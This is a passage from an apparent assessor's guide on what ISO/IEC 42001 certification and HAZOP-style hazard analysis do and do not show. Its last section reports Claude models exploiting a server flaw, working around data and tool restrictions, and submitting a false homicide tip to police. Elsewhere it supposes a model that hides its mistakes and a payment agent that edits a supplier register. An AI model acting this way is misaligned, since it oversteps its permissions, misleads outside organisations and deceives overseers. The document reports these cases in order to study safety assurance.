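| AI risk treatment | 6.1.3 | 8.3 | Decides how to deal with those risks, then does it |
| AI system impact assessment | 6.1.4 | 8.4 | Works out how the system could affect people and society |

According to Schellman, the risk assessment must consider consequences for the organisation, individuals and society. The organisation estimates each risk's likelihood and impact and compares the result with its risk criteria, the limits it has set on what it will tolerate. Cyberday's *6.1.2*, a page from a compliance software company, adds that the method must give repeatable and valid results.

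A repeatable method isn't necessarily thorough. If two teams at the payment company use the same checklist, and neither the checklist nor the teams mention the register, both will produce the same list without it, and the method will still count as repeatable. The word "valid" is more promising, because an auditor who noticed an obvious gap in the list could argue that the list isn't valid.

The impact assessment extends the search for risks beyond the company's own interests. Suppose the payment agent wrongly flags a small supplier as a fraud and withholds its money. The paying company loses nothing and may even gain some interest, but the supplier can't pay its staff that month. A company that listed only threats to its own objectives could easily leave this out. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes the impact assessment as necessary where a system could have a high impact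 on individuals, groups or society. ISO/IEC 42005, a separate standard published in May 2025, gives more detail on how to do one (ISO, 2025). An assessor who wants to know what the developer considered should ask for the impact assessment as well as the risk register.

### The controls and the Statement of Applicability

Once an organisation has decided which risks to treat, it selects controls, which are measures such as policies, tests or reviews. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls under nine objectives. Organisations don't have to implement them all. As Mohandas explains in a post for WiCyS, an association for women in cybersecurity, they must write a Statement of Applicability that justifies each inclusion or exclusion. A company that licenses its model from a supplier might exclude controls on training data and give the licence as the reason.

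The statement is one of the most useful documents to ask for, but it lists controls, not hazards. A team may mark a control on human oversight as applicable because it worried about duplicate payments, and the entry would look the same if the team had also thought of the supplier register.

Buyers should be careful with software that generates the statement automatically. Such tools may draw on the NIST comparison, which *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) examined. The paper, from Tesseract Academy, a consultancy that sells checks of AI assurance claims, counted 281 references to ISO/IEC 42001: 202 to the implementation guidance in Annex B, 79 to the clauses and none to the controls in Annex A. The guidance and the controls have matching numbers, so a tool can usually add the missing control references automatically, but it can't determine why a particular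 company does or doesn't need a control.

### Where the organisation sets its own test

Much of what an auditor checks depends on the organisation's own choices, starting with what to include. According to AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, the certified "organisation" can be a single department of a larger company. A newly formed company may get a certificate before it is fully operational if it can show suitable policies, procedures and governance structures. Its certificate would then rest on a process for finding hazards that had hardly been used on a working product.

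ISO/IEC 42001 also lets each organisation choose its risk method and define its own tolerance for harm, according to Speeki, a compliance firm. The payment company could decide that any loss up to £5,000 is low risk. Since the agent can't pay more than £5,000 without approval, every fraudulent payment it makes would count as low risk, even if it made forty in a week and lost £200,000. An auditor comparing the ratings with the company's criteria would find them consistent.

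Certifiers have some power to challenge what a client leaves out. Their work falls under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006:2025, which adds requirements for AI. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist that India's accreditation board uses to assess certifiers, includes the clauses of both. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certifier must ensure that the client's scope includes "all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system" and that the risk assessment deals with connections to services outside the scope. A payment company that licenses its model therefore can't leave the model out of its risk assessment just because another firm trained it.

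The reference to "all significant" risks is the closest these rules come to a coverage requirement. An auditor can compare the client's list with the standard's risk sources, known incidents and experience of similar companies. This may reveal that the list omits a familiar hazard, such as forged invoices, but for a new kind of agent the auditor has little to compare the list with.

### How certification works, step by step

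Suppose a firm with 60 staff sells the payment agent and licenses the language model inside it from a larger developer. The firm also sells a tool that rates suppliers' creditworthiness. It applies for a certificate with the scope "development and support of the payment agent". If the firm is certified, a customer who buys only the credit tool will see the firm's name in a list of certified companies, even though the certification audit did not cover that tool's risk process.

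The certifier reviews the application, decides what expertise the audit needs and calculates how long it will take. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) includes the number of people involved in the AI life cycle in this calculation, along with factors for adjusting it. The certifier must also take account of the risks of the client's products, which matters for AI because a small team can run a very capable model.

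Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the client needs to withhold any relevant information, such as source code or raw data. The audit goes ahead only if the auditors think they can do an adequate job without it, so a company may hold a certificate even though its auditors never saw the code.

The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors study the documents that describe the management system, including the risk assessment, and judge whether the client is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff, watch work in progress and read records to check whether people do what the documents describe. According to ISO/IEC 42006, one aim of this stage is to confirm that the client keeps to "its own policies, objectives and procedures".

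Auditors work from samples. Suppose the firm has done 40 risk assessments for different customers and skipped the questions on misuse in two of them. If an auditor picks six at random, the chance of missing both faulty ones is 34/40 × 33/39, or about 72%. The client should know about this limit, because auditors must explain it at the closing meeting and put a disclaimer in their report. Reading all 40 would catch the two faulty assessments, but it wouldn't reveal a hazard that the firm had left out of every assessment.

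When auditors find a departure from a requirement, they record it as a nonconformity and cite the requirement and the evidence. A major nonconformity, broadly one that casts doubt on whether the management system can work as intended, blocks the certificate until the certifier has verified the correction. For a minor one, the certifier only has to accept the company's plan to fix it, so a company can receive a certificate before it has corrected its minor nonconformities.

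This procedure is poorly suited to missing hazards. If an auditor asks whether the payment agent can edit the register, the firm will presumably look into it. But to record a nonconformity, the auditor has to show which requirement the firm broke by not thinking of this earlier. The auditor may note an opportunity for improvement instead, but can't recommend a specific solution, because certifiers must not consult for the companies they certify. An auditor who sees signs of an immediate and significant risk must report it to the client and, if possible, to the certifier.

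People who took no part in the audit then decide whether to grant the certificate. The certificate lasts three years. The certifier conducts a surveillance audit in each of the first two years and a recertification audit in the third. Surveillance audits needn't cover the whole system, but they always cover complaints, changes and the client's progress on earlier nonconformities.

A developer may release several models between two visits. Certified companies must tell their certifier without delay about anything that may affect the management system's ability to meet the standard. ISO/IEC 17021-1 gives examples such as new owners, new sites and major changes to processes, but a new model isn't among them. The developer might reasonably decide that replacing one language model with another leaves its management system unchanged, even if the new model is much more likely to work around a rejected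 payment.

### What the certifiers themselves must know

Accreditation bodies now assess AI certifiers against ISO/IEC 42006. Auditors need at least four years of work experience in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI. They also need 24 hours of relevant training and a record of earlier audits. The audit team as a whole must know ISO/IEC 23894 and be able to trace signs of serious incidents back to the part of the management system that failed.

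This background is reasonable for checking whether a company follows its own process, but limited for judging whether the process has missed something about an advanced model, since a year of AI work need not include any safety testing. Certifiers can bring in technical experts, who advise the auditors but are not allowed to act as auditors. An assessor should ask whether the audit team had any such experts.

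Tesseract Academy points out that ISO/IEC 42001 appeared in December 2023, but ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, appeared only in July 2025. For the roughly 19 months in between, certifiers sold certificates while accreditation bodies relied on more general requirements. Even now, a lead auditor may have qualified through information security audits, because NABCB's checklist allows a transition period of up to two years after the year of publication. An early certificate still has some value, but a buyer should find out which rules applied to the most recent audit.

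### What the certificate does not attest

ISO/IEC 17021-1 prohibits a certified company from implying that the certifier has approved a product, or from putting the certification mark on a product or its packaging. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certificate must carry a notice that it doesn't authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. If the payment firm advertised a "certified safe payment agent", a customer could complain to the certifier, which would have to act on the misleading claim and could suspend the certificate.

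The audit doesn't check legal compliance either, as ISO/IEC 17021-1 notes. In particular, the European Commission considers that ISO/IEC 42001 does not match the EU's AI Act.

Some companies claim more for their certificates than the audits were designed to show. Anaplan, which sells planning software, writes that few vendors can point to an independently audited system that "actually proves" their commitments to transparency and accountability. The audit wasn't designed to determine whether Anaplan's software is transparent to a customer whose forecast was wrong.

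Companies that pass an audit can also differ widely in how well they do the work. Surve and colleagues invented audit records for a company with a fleet of autonomous vehicles and scored each practice on such things as monitoring and consistent use. In their data, 89.9% of the entries conformed to ISO/IEC 42001. Only 34.3% of the conforming entries met their definition of high assurance, and the figure ranged from 22.4% to 46.2% when they changed that definition. These numbers don't measure how real companies perform, but they show that an auditor could pass two companies with very different practices and leave customers unable to tell them apart.

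### The certificates that AI developers hold

The think tank CEPA reports that AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all have ISO/IEC 42001 certification. A list of certified companies doesn't give the scope of each certification, which determines what the auditors examined. Certifiers must state the scope and several other details on the certificate, so a buyer should read it.

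| On the certificate | What to check |
|---|---|
| Name and sites | Does the legal entity that signs the contract appear, with the offices where it develops the system? |
| Scope | Does it include the product, and does it mention development or training? |
| Dates | Is the certificate current, and when is recertification due? |
| Certifier and identification code | Can the certifier confirm that the certificate is valid? |
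| Version of the Statement of Applicability | Is it the version that the company has supplied? |

Anthropic's public pages show why a certificate's scope needs attention. The company announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, before ISO/IEC 42006 existed. The issuer, Schellman, had been accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 only since September 2024. According to Tesseract Academy, it was the first certifier to receive that accreditation from the US accreditation board. Anthropic's entry in a public registry, Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for Anthropic, PBC*, dates from October 2025. On a three-year cycle, recertification would be due around the start of 2028.

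In a help article, Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API. The article directs readers to another page for consumer products and doesn't mention model training. A business customer can reasonably conclude that the certificate is relevant to the products it buys. To find out whether the auditors also looked at how Anthropic manages risk during model training, the customer has to read the scope on the certificate, which Anthropic provides through its Trust Center.

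A certificate's scope makes a large difference to its value as evidence. Suppose one developer's scope is "provision of the model to business customers" and another's is "design, training, testing and provision of the model". The first could conform fully by having good procedures for access, complaints and outages. If its model had learned during training to hide its mistakes from users, the work most likely to reveal this would fall outside the audit. The second developer might miss the problem too, but its auditors would have had reason to ask how it looks for such behaviour.

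Checking that a certificate is genuine can take some work. Tesseract Academy found that IAF CertSearch, an international database, doesn't let users list certificates by certifier. It also found no mention of ISO/IEC 42001 in the register of UKAS, the British accreditation body, although the certifier BSI had announced its UKAS accreditation for the standard nine months earlier. A buyer who finds nothing in a register should therefore ask the certifier before concluding that a claim is false.

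### The case for certification

Defenders of certification can accept all these limits and still argue that it makes companies safer. CEPA acknowledges that the certificate doesn't guarantee accurate answers from ChatGPT or prevent misuse of Claude, but argues that it gives nervous corporate customers valuable evidence that an outside auditor has examined how the company manages AI. Most customers couldn't send their own auditors into OpenAI or Microsoft, and a small customer may have no other independent evidence.

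The process also produces records. SIS Certifications' *Documentation required for ISO/IEC 42001:2023 certifications* (2024), a certifier's checklist, starts with a manual, the organisation's role, the people its AI affects or concerns, and the scope. Much of this is administrative, but a company that has to write down whom its system concerns may notice a group it had ignored. A later reviewer can also find a gap far more easily in a written risk assessment than in an engineer's memory.

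Requiring a risk assessment can lead a company to find hazards. Schellman reports that the company StackAware found it was vulnerable to AI-related cybersecurity risks when it did its risk assessment for ISO/IEC 42001. This is a single case from a firm that sells certification, and StackAware might have found the same risks without the standard. Still, a company that had never done such an assessment would probably find something in its first one.

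Perhaps the best argument for certification is that auditors return. A company that assesses risk only once will struggle to explain at the next audit why its risk register hasn't changed while its product has. Auditors also review complaints and corrective actions every year, which makes it harder to ignore a hazard that customers have reported.

These benefits are real but mostly concern diligence. They can also improve coverage, though neither the certifier nor the buyer can tell from the certificate by how much. A company with no process has the most to gain. For a leading AI developer that already tests its models extensively, the audit may add few hazards to the list.

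### Questions to put to a certificate holder

A buyer or assessor can learn much more from a certificate holder's answers than from the certificate. Tesseract Academy recommends asking for the certificate number, the certifier's accreditation details and the Statement of Applicability together. The list below adds questions about hazards to these requests.

1. What are the certificate number and the exact scope? Does the scope include the product we are buying, and does it cover training the model or only providing it?
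2. Who issued the certificate, and when did that certifier get its accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001? Accreditation for another standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, doesn't carry across.
3. Did the most recent audit follow ISO/IEC 42006, and did the team include anyone with experience of testing systems like this one?
4. Which Annex A controls did you exclude, and why?
5. What level of harm do your risk criteria treat as acceptable? Do they add up repeated small losses, and do they count harm to people who aren't your customers?
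6. How did you look for hazards in this product, and who took part? "We followed ISO/IEC 42001" isn't an answer, because the standard leaves the method open.
7. Did the auditors read this product's risk assessment and impact assessment, or did their sample contain only other products?
8. What did you withhold from the auditors?
9. Which nonconformities and opportunities for improvement did they record, and which are still open?
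10. What have you changed since the last audit? If you replaced the model or gave it new permissions, did you repeat the risk assessment?
11. Which hazards have you added to the list in the past year, and how did you learn of each one? If most came from incidents, the planned search is missing things. If you added none while the product changed, you may have stopped looking.

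## Look at how many hazards standard methods have missed

The chemical industry has used standard methods to search for hazards for decades. *PHAs* (Miller and Lakhani, 2025) traces HAZOP to 1963, when a three-person team at Imperial Chemical Industries spent several months analysing the design of a phenol plant. *Automated HAZOP revisited* (Taylor, 2017) calls HAZOP an almost universally accepted approach. In 1992 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued a rule that requires companies to do a process hazard analysis (PHA), often a HAZOP, for processes involving certain highly hazardous chemicals, and to repeat it at least every five years.

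An assessor can look at many accidents at chemical plants whose owners had already searched for hazards. The AI standards are too new to have such a record. Researchers have worked back from accidents and compared two studies of the same plant to estimate what the chemical industry's searches miss.

### Working back from accidents

*Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (Kaszniak, 2009) examines how hazard analyses go wrong, using findings from the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates serious chemical accidents. According to *Results Matter*, by the process engineer MacGregor, Kaszniak covered 21 major accidents between 1998 and 2008, which killed 39 people and injured 282. The most common deficiency in the hazard analyses was failing to identify credible causes.

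The sample is small and includes only disasters. Kaszniak was also looking for problems in hazard analyses, so the ranking doesn't show whether these problems mattered more than, say, poor maintenance. In the journal version, Kaszniak (2010) blamed companies for failing to apply the techniques or continuing to misapply them, not the techniques themselves.

Baybutt (2016), in *Process Safety Incidents*, examined a larger sample that included 68 completed CSB investigations. Wherever a company had done a hazard analysis, Baybutt found deficiencies in it. Some analyses had not identified the accident that later happened, and some relied on safeguards that were too general. Baybutt concluded that companies can't rely on compliance with the existing rules to protect them.

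However, only 28 of the 68 accidents happened in processes that the OSHA rule covered. The rule didn't require a hazard analysis at the other 40 sites, and an accident at a plant that never did one can't show how well the method works. Hazard analysis was also seldom the only thing that went wrong. Primatech's *Causes of Process Safety Incidents*, a summary of the same research, gives an average of five problems per accident and a maximum of 13.

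### Studies that put little blame on hazard analysis

In the most recent study, however, hazard analysis was never the primary factor in an incident, although it was sometimes a secondary one. *From Reports to Insights* (Al-Douri, Farmer and colleagues, 2026) classified 81 US incidents from March 2020 to January 2025, which caused 14 deaths, 65 serious injuries and $3.5 billion in property damage. It gave each incident one primary factor and any number of secondary ones. The most common primary factors were the condition of equipment (22 incidents), human and organisational factors (19) and operating procedures (11).

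This result gives HAZOP some support, but less than it seems to, because of how the study was designed. The researchers worked from short summaries of incidents that the CSB had chosen not to investigate fully, which may not mention what was in a hazard analysis done years earlier. They also defined the primary factor as the one that led directly to the incident. If a corroded pipe leaked, they would probably choose the condition of the equipment, even if the hazard analysis had never mentioned corrosion. Safety culture was never a primary factor either, and few safety engineers would conclude that it doesn't matter. Some missed hazards may also have been counted under "hazard awareness and identification", which was a separate category.

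In *Factors contributing to US chemical plant process safety incidents*, Wang, Henriksen and colleagues (2021) got a similar result from 79 incidents at chemical manufacturers. Hazard analysis wasn't among their nine leading factors. Everyday hazard awareness, which they counted separately, came seventh. More than half of the incidents were in the lowest severity group they included, and an industry association sponsored the work. They also report that in an earlier study of 60 CSB investigations, by Fyffe and colleagues, hazard analysis and hazard recognition were both among the seven most common factors. OSHA's inspectors do find faults in hazard analyses, though, and the requirement to do one was among the five parts of the process safety rule cited most often for violations in the chemical industry.

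The largest sample comes from the Minerals Management Service, which used to regulate US offshore oil and gas. According to *Ensuring HAZOP Quality*, a conference paper, the agency found that problems with hazard identification had contributed to 13% of 1,443 incidents. This broad sample probably includes many minor incidents with familiar causes, which may explain part of the difference from Kaszniak's 21 disasters.

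### Why accidents are a poor sample of hazards

None of these percentages measures coverage, because accident samples leave out the hazards that a team found and controlled. Suppose 1,000 plants have ten serious hazards each, and each plant's hazard analysis finds nine. Over the next decade, each hazard found has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident, because the plant has controls against it, while each missed hazard has a 1 in 50 chance.

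| | Hazards | Chance of an accident | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 9,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9 |
| Missed | 1,000 | 1 in 50 | 20 |

Investigators would trace 20 of the 29 accidents, or 69%, to a missed hazard, even though the analyses had found 90% of the hazards. Someone who read only the accident reports would badly underrate the method.

The same reasoning makes a low percentage stronger evidence of good coverage. If missed hazards are at least as likely to cause accidents as listed ones, and only 13% of accidents involve a missed hazard, then the searches missed at most 13% of the hazards. That would be a good result for HAZOP, but the estimate depends on investigators noticing and recording every missed hazard, and it ignores severity.

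Many missed hazards aren't in the statistics because they haven't caused an accident yet. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues point out in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, an early 1990s survey of offshore HAZOP practice, that some failures are tolerable only if they are extremely rare. About fifteen years without an accident can't show that a platform is free of such problems.

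Investigators also know what happened. *Post-Incident Retrospective Process Assessment*, a US National Academies chapter on accident investigation, warns that events look more foreseeable afterwards than they did at the time, and suggests checking the hazard analyses of similar plants. If those teams had anticipated the same chain of events, the team at the damaged plant could reasonably have done so too. If none of them had, the investigators should suspect that hindsight is influencing their judgment. This check helps investigators judge whether a team was diligent, but a hazard that every team in an industry overlooks is still a gap in coverage, and just as dangerous to the people working near it.

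### Two studies of the same plant

Comparing two studies of the same plant avoids selecting for accidents. MacGregor did this for three oil and gas facilities. Each had already undergone a HAZOP with an experienced leader, and the companies were satisfied with the results. MacGregor then applied a rival method, Process Flow Failure Modes, to the same drawings without opening the HAZOP worksheets.

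The rival method starts from causes, whereas HAZOP starts from deviations. Before the meeting, the leader follows the flow through the plant and asks what happens if each component fails or an operator makes a mistake. The team then works through this list of causes and adds any that the leader missed.

| Facility | Causes listed by HAZOP | Causes listed by the rival method | HAZOP as a share of the rival |
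|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy oil facility | 58 | 93 | 62% |
| Natural gas well | 67 | 119 | 56% |
| Delayed coking unit | 688 | 1,470 | 47% |

The first two rows leave out duplicates, but they are included in the HAZOP figure for the coking unit, where a refinery heats heavy oil until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. To allow for this, MacGregor deleted every cause that appeared in both reviews of the unit. That left 95 causes that only the HAZOP team had found and 1,024 that only the rival review had found. The other 446 of the rival review's 1,470 causes must have matched causes in the HAZOP, so the two reviews together found about 1,565 different causes (446 + 95 + 1,024), of which the HAZOP found roughly 35%.

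At the heavy oil facility, the HAZOP team did almost as well as the rival method in the first section of the plant and better in the second. It listed 18 causes in the third section, where the rival method listed 46, and two in the fourth, where the rival method listed ten. MacGregor suggests that the team was tired or running out of time. There was no such decline at the gas well.

There are good reasons not to treat these numbers as a measure of HAZOP's coverage. MacGregor promotes the rival method and judges HAZOP against it. For the first two facilities, the rival method's list was desk work that no team had reviewed, so it may include causes that people who knew the plant would have dismissed. Teams carried out two full reviews of the coking unit, but the second took place later and used a diagram that staff had checked against the equipment, so some of its advantage may come from better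 information.

HAZOP also found causes that the rival method missed. At the heavy oil facility, the team listed five causes concerning the location of equipment, how often staff clean the pipes, and maintenance. Nobody could have found these from the drawings, and only people who worked there would have known about them.

More importantly, MacGregor counted causes, and one hazard can have many causes. For the payment agent, "the money goes to a stranger" is one hazard whether the team lists two causes or ten. A HAZOP that misses half the causes may therefore still record nearly all the hazards. But a missed cause can lead to harm if no safeguard covers it, as when the agent edits the supplier register and nothing stops the payment.

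The counts don't reflect severity either. MacGregor guesses that about one in ten missed causes could lead to a release of dangerous material, and that a tenth of those have no adequate safeguard. By that guess, only about ten of the 1,024 extra causes at the coking unit would be serious and unprotected.

The recommendations give a slightly better idea of importance, because a team usually makes one when it thinks the existing protection is inadequate. The 1,024 causes found only by the rival method led to 111 recommendations, about four times as many as the 27 from the 95 causes found only by HAZOP. But the causes that only HAZOP found were more likely to need action.

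Another 29 recommendations came from equipment that the HAZOP hadn't examined, including pumps, furnace parts and a waste oil system. Several dealt with a possible mix-up between two waste oil systems that could make a tank fail and release hot, flammable fluid. MacGregor notes that crowded drawings can lead a HAZOP team to overlook equipment. An assessor who checked only the worksheets would find nothing wrong with them.

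The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads and audits hazard analyses, reports a very different figure. At several sites, it had two equally expert teams do a hazard analysis of the same unit. Their findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other found. The consultancy doesn't say how many sites or scenarios this covered, so it is hard to know how reliable the figures are.

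Even accurate teams tend to miss the same hazards when they have the same training and drawings, so high agreement between them doesn't prove high coverage. Comparing two teams' lists can give an estimate of how many hazards both missed, but the estimate depends on an assumption about how independent their mistakes are.

Better experiments seem to be rare. In many HAZOPs, one team might divide a plant into 20 sections and another into 40. Primatech expects the two teams to get equivalent results but acknowledges that nobody has proved this empirically. Pasman and Rogers note in *HAZOP* that nobody has organised a trial of the various HAZOP computer tools on the same cases.

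### How a HAZOP goes wrong

To judge what conformance is worth, an assessor needs to know why teams miss hazards. Wu and Lind (2017), in *Combining empirical knowledge and first principles qualitative and quantitative models in HAZOP*, reproduce an analysis by Qadir of what can cause a flawed HAZOP. Qadir used a fault tree, a diagram that works back from an unwanted result to everything that could produce it, to identify 17 possible sources.

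Qadir sorted these into four constraints, six errors and seven omissions. The table below groups them by whether following the method would have helped.

| Type of failure | Sources in the fault tree |
|---|---|
| The team departs from good practice or works from bad information | It leaves out a valid guide word, a key process variable, non-routine operation, human factors, or external events such as earthquakes. It ignores past incidents. The drawings are out of date, safety information is missing, or the safe operating limits are wrong. |
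| The organisation sets up the study badly | The method is unsuitable, the scope leaves something out, or there is too little time or money. |
| The team follows the method and still fails | The method has inherent limits, nobody has the necessary knowledge, or the team makes a mistake in its analysis. |
| The team finds the hazard but misjudges the protection | It relies on a safeguard that isn't independent or that nobody maintains. |

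The first row has nine of the 17 sources, but this doesn't mean they cause half of all missed hazards, because the tree shows only what can go wrong, not how often.

Two of the accidents that Qadir matched to the tree show the difference between the rows. After an explosion killed five people at a Formosa Plastics plant in Illinois in 2004, OSHA cited the company for leaving out key guide words for batch processes. An auditor could have found this omission before the explosion by comparing the worksheets with the company's own list of guide words. At T2 Laboratories in Florida, where a reaction ran out of control in 2007, the underlying problem was poor knowledge of the reaction's hazards. An auditor there could have confirmed that every guide word had an entry without learning about the danger.

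Many accidents belong in more than one row. A fatal 2001 accident at a BP Amoco plant in Georgia appears under four sources. The hazards of the chemical reaction were poorly understood, but the company had also ignored earlier incidents, failed to identify safe operating limits, and left start-up and shutdown out of the analysis. An auditor would have had several faults to find, but it's harder to say whether fixing them would have led the team to identify the reaction's hazards.

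### Whether following the method would have helped

The value of conformance depends on how many hazards teams miss because they depart from the method. Suppose hazard analyses typically miss 40 out of 100 equally serious hazards. If departures cause 30 of those misses, a team that follows the method fully will miss only ten, and good evidence of conformance is very reassuring. If departures cause only ten, the team will still miss 30.

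Nobody has measured this proportion. Kaszniak's explanation suggests that departures matter most, and the Process Improvement Institute is more confident of this. It claims that a well-run HAZOP finds nearly all major accident scenarios in advance, and that when accidents happen at plants with good studies, the scenario is usually already in the report.

The consultancy's definition of "well-run" requires the team to have an experienced leader, experts from the unit, accurate drawings and procedures, and a good understanding of the process technology. The team must also analyse start-up, shutdown and maintenance separately. More than 80% of the thousands of HAZOPs that the consultancy has audited failed to cover these non-routine operations properly. *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis* (Tew and Bridges, 2017), written by two of its consultants, adds that most analyses address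 less than 10% of the hazards in such operations. Fewer than about 30% of analyses deal with damage from causes such as corrosion.

If these figures are roughly right, an ordinary HAZOP is much worse at finding hazards than the well-run studies the consultancy defends. An assessor shouldn't apply the consultancy's claim about those studies to a developer who has shown only that a HAZOP took place.

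Another problem with the claim is that no accident could count against the method if every missed hazard is taken as evidence that the study wasn't well run. When a site didn't understand its own chemistry, for example, the consultancy blames poor management of safety information. That may often be correct, but it treats missing knowledge as another departure from good practice.

The evidence on non-routine operations is less clear than the consultancy suggests. It says 70–80% of major accidents happen during non-routine operations, but Wang and colleagues found that about 75% of their incidents happened during normal operation, and Al-Douri and colleagues found that 41 of their 81 did. The figures differ partly because Al-Douri and colleagues counted maintenance on running equipment as normal operation. Severity may also explain some of the difference. In a Dutch study that Wang and colleagues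 describe, 60% of the incidents happened during normal operation, but four of the five deaths happened during maintenance.

MacGregor agrees that some teams take shortcuts, but thinks HAZOP itself is partly responsible. A valve left in the wrong position can be hard to describe as a deviation, and teams may think up complicated causes to fit a guide word while missing a simple one, such as a single failed pump. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, goes further and argues that HAZOP and other traditional tools assume that accidents begin with component failures or deviations. In modern systems, software can do exactly what its developers intended and still cause an accident. Leveson gives the example of an explosion at a Shell plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, where deliberate features of the control software had made a reaction harder for the operators to control.

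Everyone in this argument has a stake in it, since the consultancy leads HAZOPs and MacGregor and Leveson each advocate a competing method. Still, Leveson's criticism fits the payment agent, which can pay a fraudster without any part of it failing.

It can be difficult to tell a misapplied method from a limited one. The coking unit's HAZOP didn't consider fires, which MacGregor calls a shortcut. But the team used a standard list of 15 deviations, and a company whose list has no entry for fire could follow its own procedure perfectly and get the same result. Miller and Lakhani describe a similar habit, in which teams often dismiss a severe scenario because it would need two independent failures at once ("double jeopardy"). Yet major accidents rarely have a single cause. A rule like this removes rare, severe scenarios in particular, so counting missed hazards may understate the gap in coverage.

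Companies have long adapted HAZOP to suit themselves. Rushton and colleagues surveyed ten offshore operators and found that a large majority had modified the industry's HAZOP guidelines. Asked what a HAZOP contributes to a safety case, a majority called it evidence of good engineering practice, and only a small minority regarded it as a source of all the accident scenarios involving the process. Ten companies can't represent an industry, but the respondents commissioned such studies.

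For an AI system, the assessor can start with the failures that an audit can catch. The payment agent's equivalents of start-up and maintenance might include a model update, an outage at the bank, or staff rerunning failed payments with the usual limits switched off. If the HAZOP covered only normal invoices, it has the same gap the consultancy reports in most chemical plants, and the developer can fix it by extending the study. Missing knowledge is harder to fix. Teams know much less about a newly trained model than about pumps and valves, so a larger share of the missed hazards is likely to remain even when they follow the method perfectly.

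## Test the claim against an AI incident

An incident can reveal a hazard that is missing from the file, which nobody could find by reading the file alone. An assessor can take a past incident and ask whether an organisation could have followed a given standard in full and still had no entry for the hazard involved. This is a back-test, like running a trading strategy on last year's prices.

### How to run a back-test

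The assessor needs the standard and a good account of the incident.

1. Describe the hazard in words that a team could have written before the incident.
2. Look for a prompt in the standard, such as a guide word or a heading, that could have led a team to it.
3. Write the most ordinary record you can that conforms to the standard and leaves the hazard out.
4. Judge how odd that record would look to an auditor.

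The wording in step 1 can decide the result. A fair description is specific enough to suggest a control. For example, "the agent can edit suppliers' bank details" suggests removing that permission. "The agent pays a fraudster £4,900 on a Tuesday afternoon" is too detailed, because no team would have written it before the incident. "The agent does something unintended" is so vague that any team could claim credit for it.

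Step 3 nearly always succeeds because none of these standards guarantees a complete list, so Step 4 is more informative. If the record conforms only because the team gave a silly answer to an obvious prompt, conformance is fairly good evidence against that kind of omission, but it is weak evidence if the record looks normal.

### What Claude did

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of action that Claude models took on real websites and servers. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions on data, and got around limits in their own tool for fetching web pages. US government agencies ran some of the sites. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

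The best-known case involves a false tip to the police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's account. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logins, new accounts, purchases, the entry of personal data and destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions". On 18 July it reached a page with a tip form for an unsolved homicide. It submitted a tip, without a name, saying it had seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description.

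The tip was marked as spam and never reached an investigator. Police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

### Four standards and one false tip

A fair description of this hazard might be "the model sends false information to a real organisation while doing tasks on live websites". This description suggests several controls, such as blocking submissions or using copies of the sites.

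Anthropic's internal hazard records aren't public, so this section uses an imaginary team that runs the same kind of evaluation to analyze what each standard would allow. The analysis is not evidence of what Anthropic's staff did or didn't write down. Anthropic holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate; the other standards are here for comparison.

| Standard and analysis | Prompt that could have raised the hazard | Ordinary record that conforms without it |
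|---|---|---|
| IEC 61882, HAZOP | AS WELL AS, applied to the model's action on the page | "Also creates an account. Safeguard: instructions forbid it. No action." |
| MIL-STD-882E, functional hazard analysis | What happens if the function "submit a form" misbehaves? | Lists only failures that could injure people or damage property or the environment |
| ISO/IEC 23894, risk sources | Complexity of environment; level of automation | Lists threats to the company's model, data and reputation |
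| ISO/IEC 42001, risk assessment | Consequences for individuals and society | Covers the products sold to customers, not the evaluation |

The HAZOP team has a good chance of finding the hazard. If it applies OTHER THAN to the property "text entered on the page", someone may well suggest that the text could be untrue. But a team can apply every guide word and think of other things, as in the table. A HAZOP also looks for departures from the design intent, and the instructions allowed form submissions. A strict study leader could therefore rule that submitting a form was not a deviation, and the worksheet would still be complete.

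Once a functional analysis lists "submit a form" as a function, the analyst has to consider what happens if the model submits the wrong thing. But the Department of Defense limits its definition of a hazard to death, injury, illness and damage. An analyst could connect a false tip to an injury by imagining that detectives stop an innocent person in the street, but many would not carry the reasoning that far. The contract may also not have required this analysis.

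A team using ISO/IEC 23894 would find its headings relevant, since a random sample of the web is a very complex environment. Starting with assets helped with the supplier register, but it helps less here because the police tip line doesn't belong to the company. The team might still identify the risk involving the tip line by considering the company's reputation. If the team missed it, an auditor would have no requirement to cite.

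ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to consider people outside it, so an auditor could object to a risk assessment that never mentions them. The risk of the false tip could most easily go unassessed because of the certification's scope. A company certified for its commercial products can have thorough assessments of each product and none for a research evaluation.

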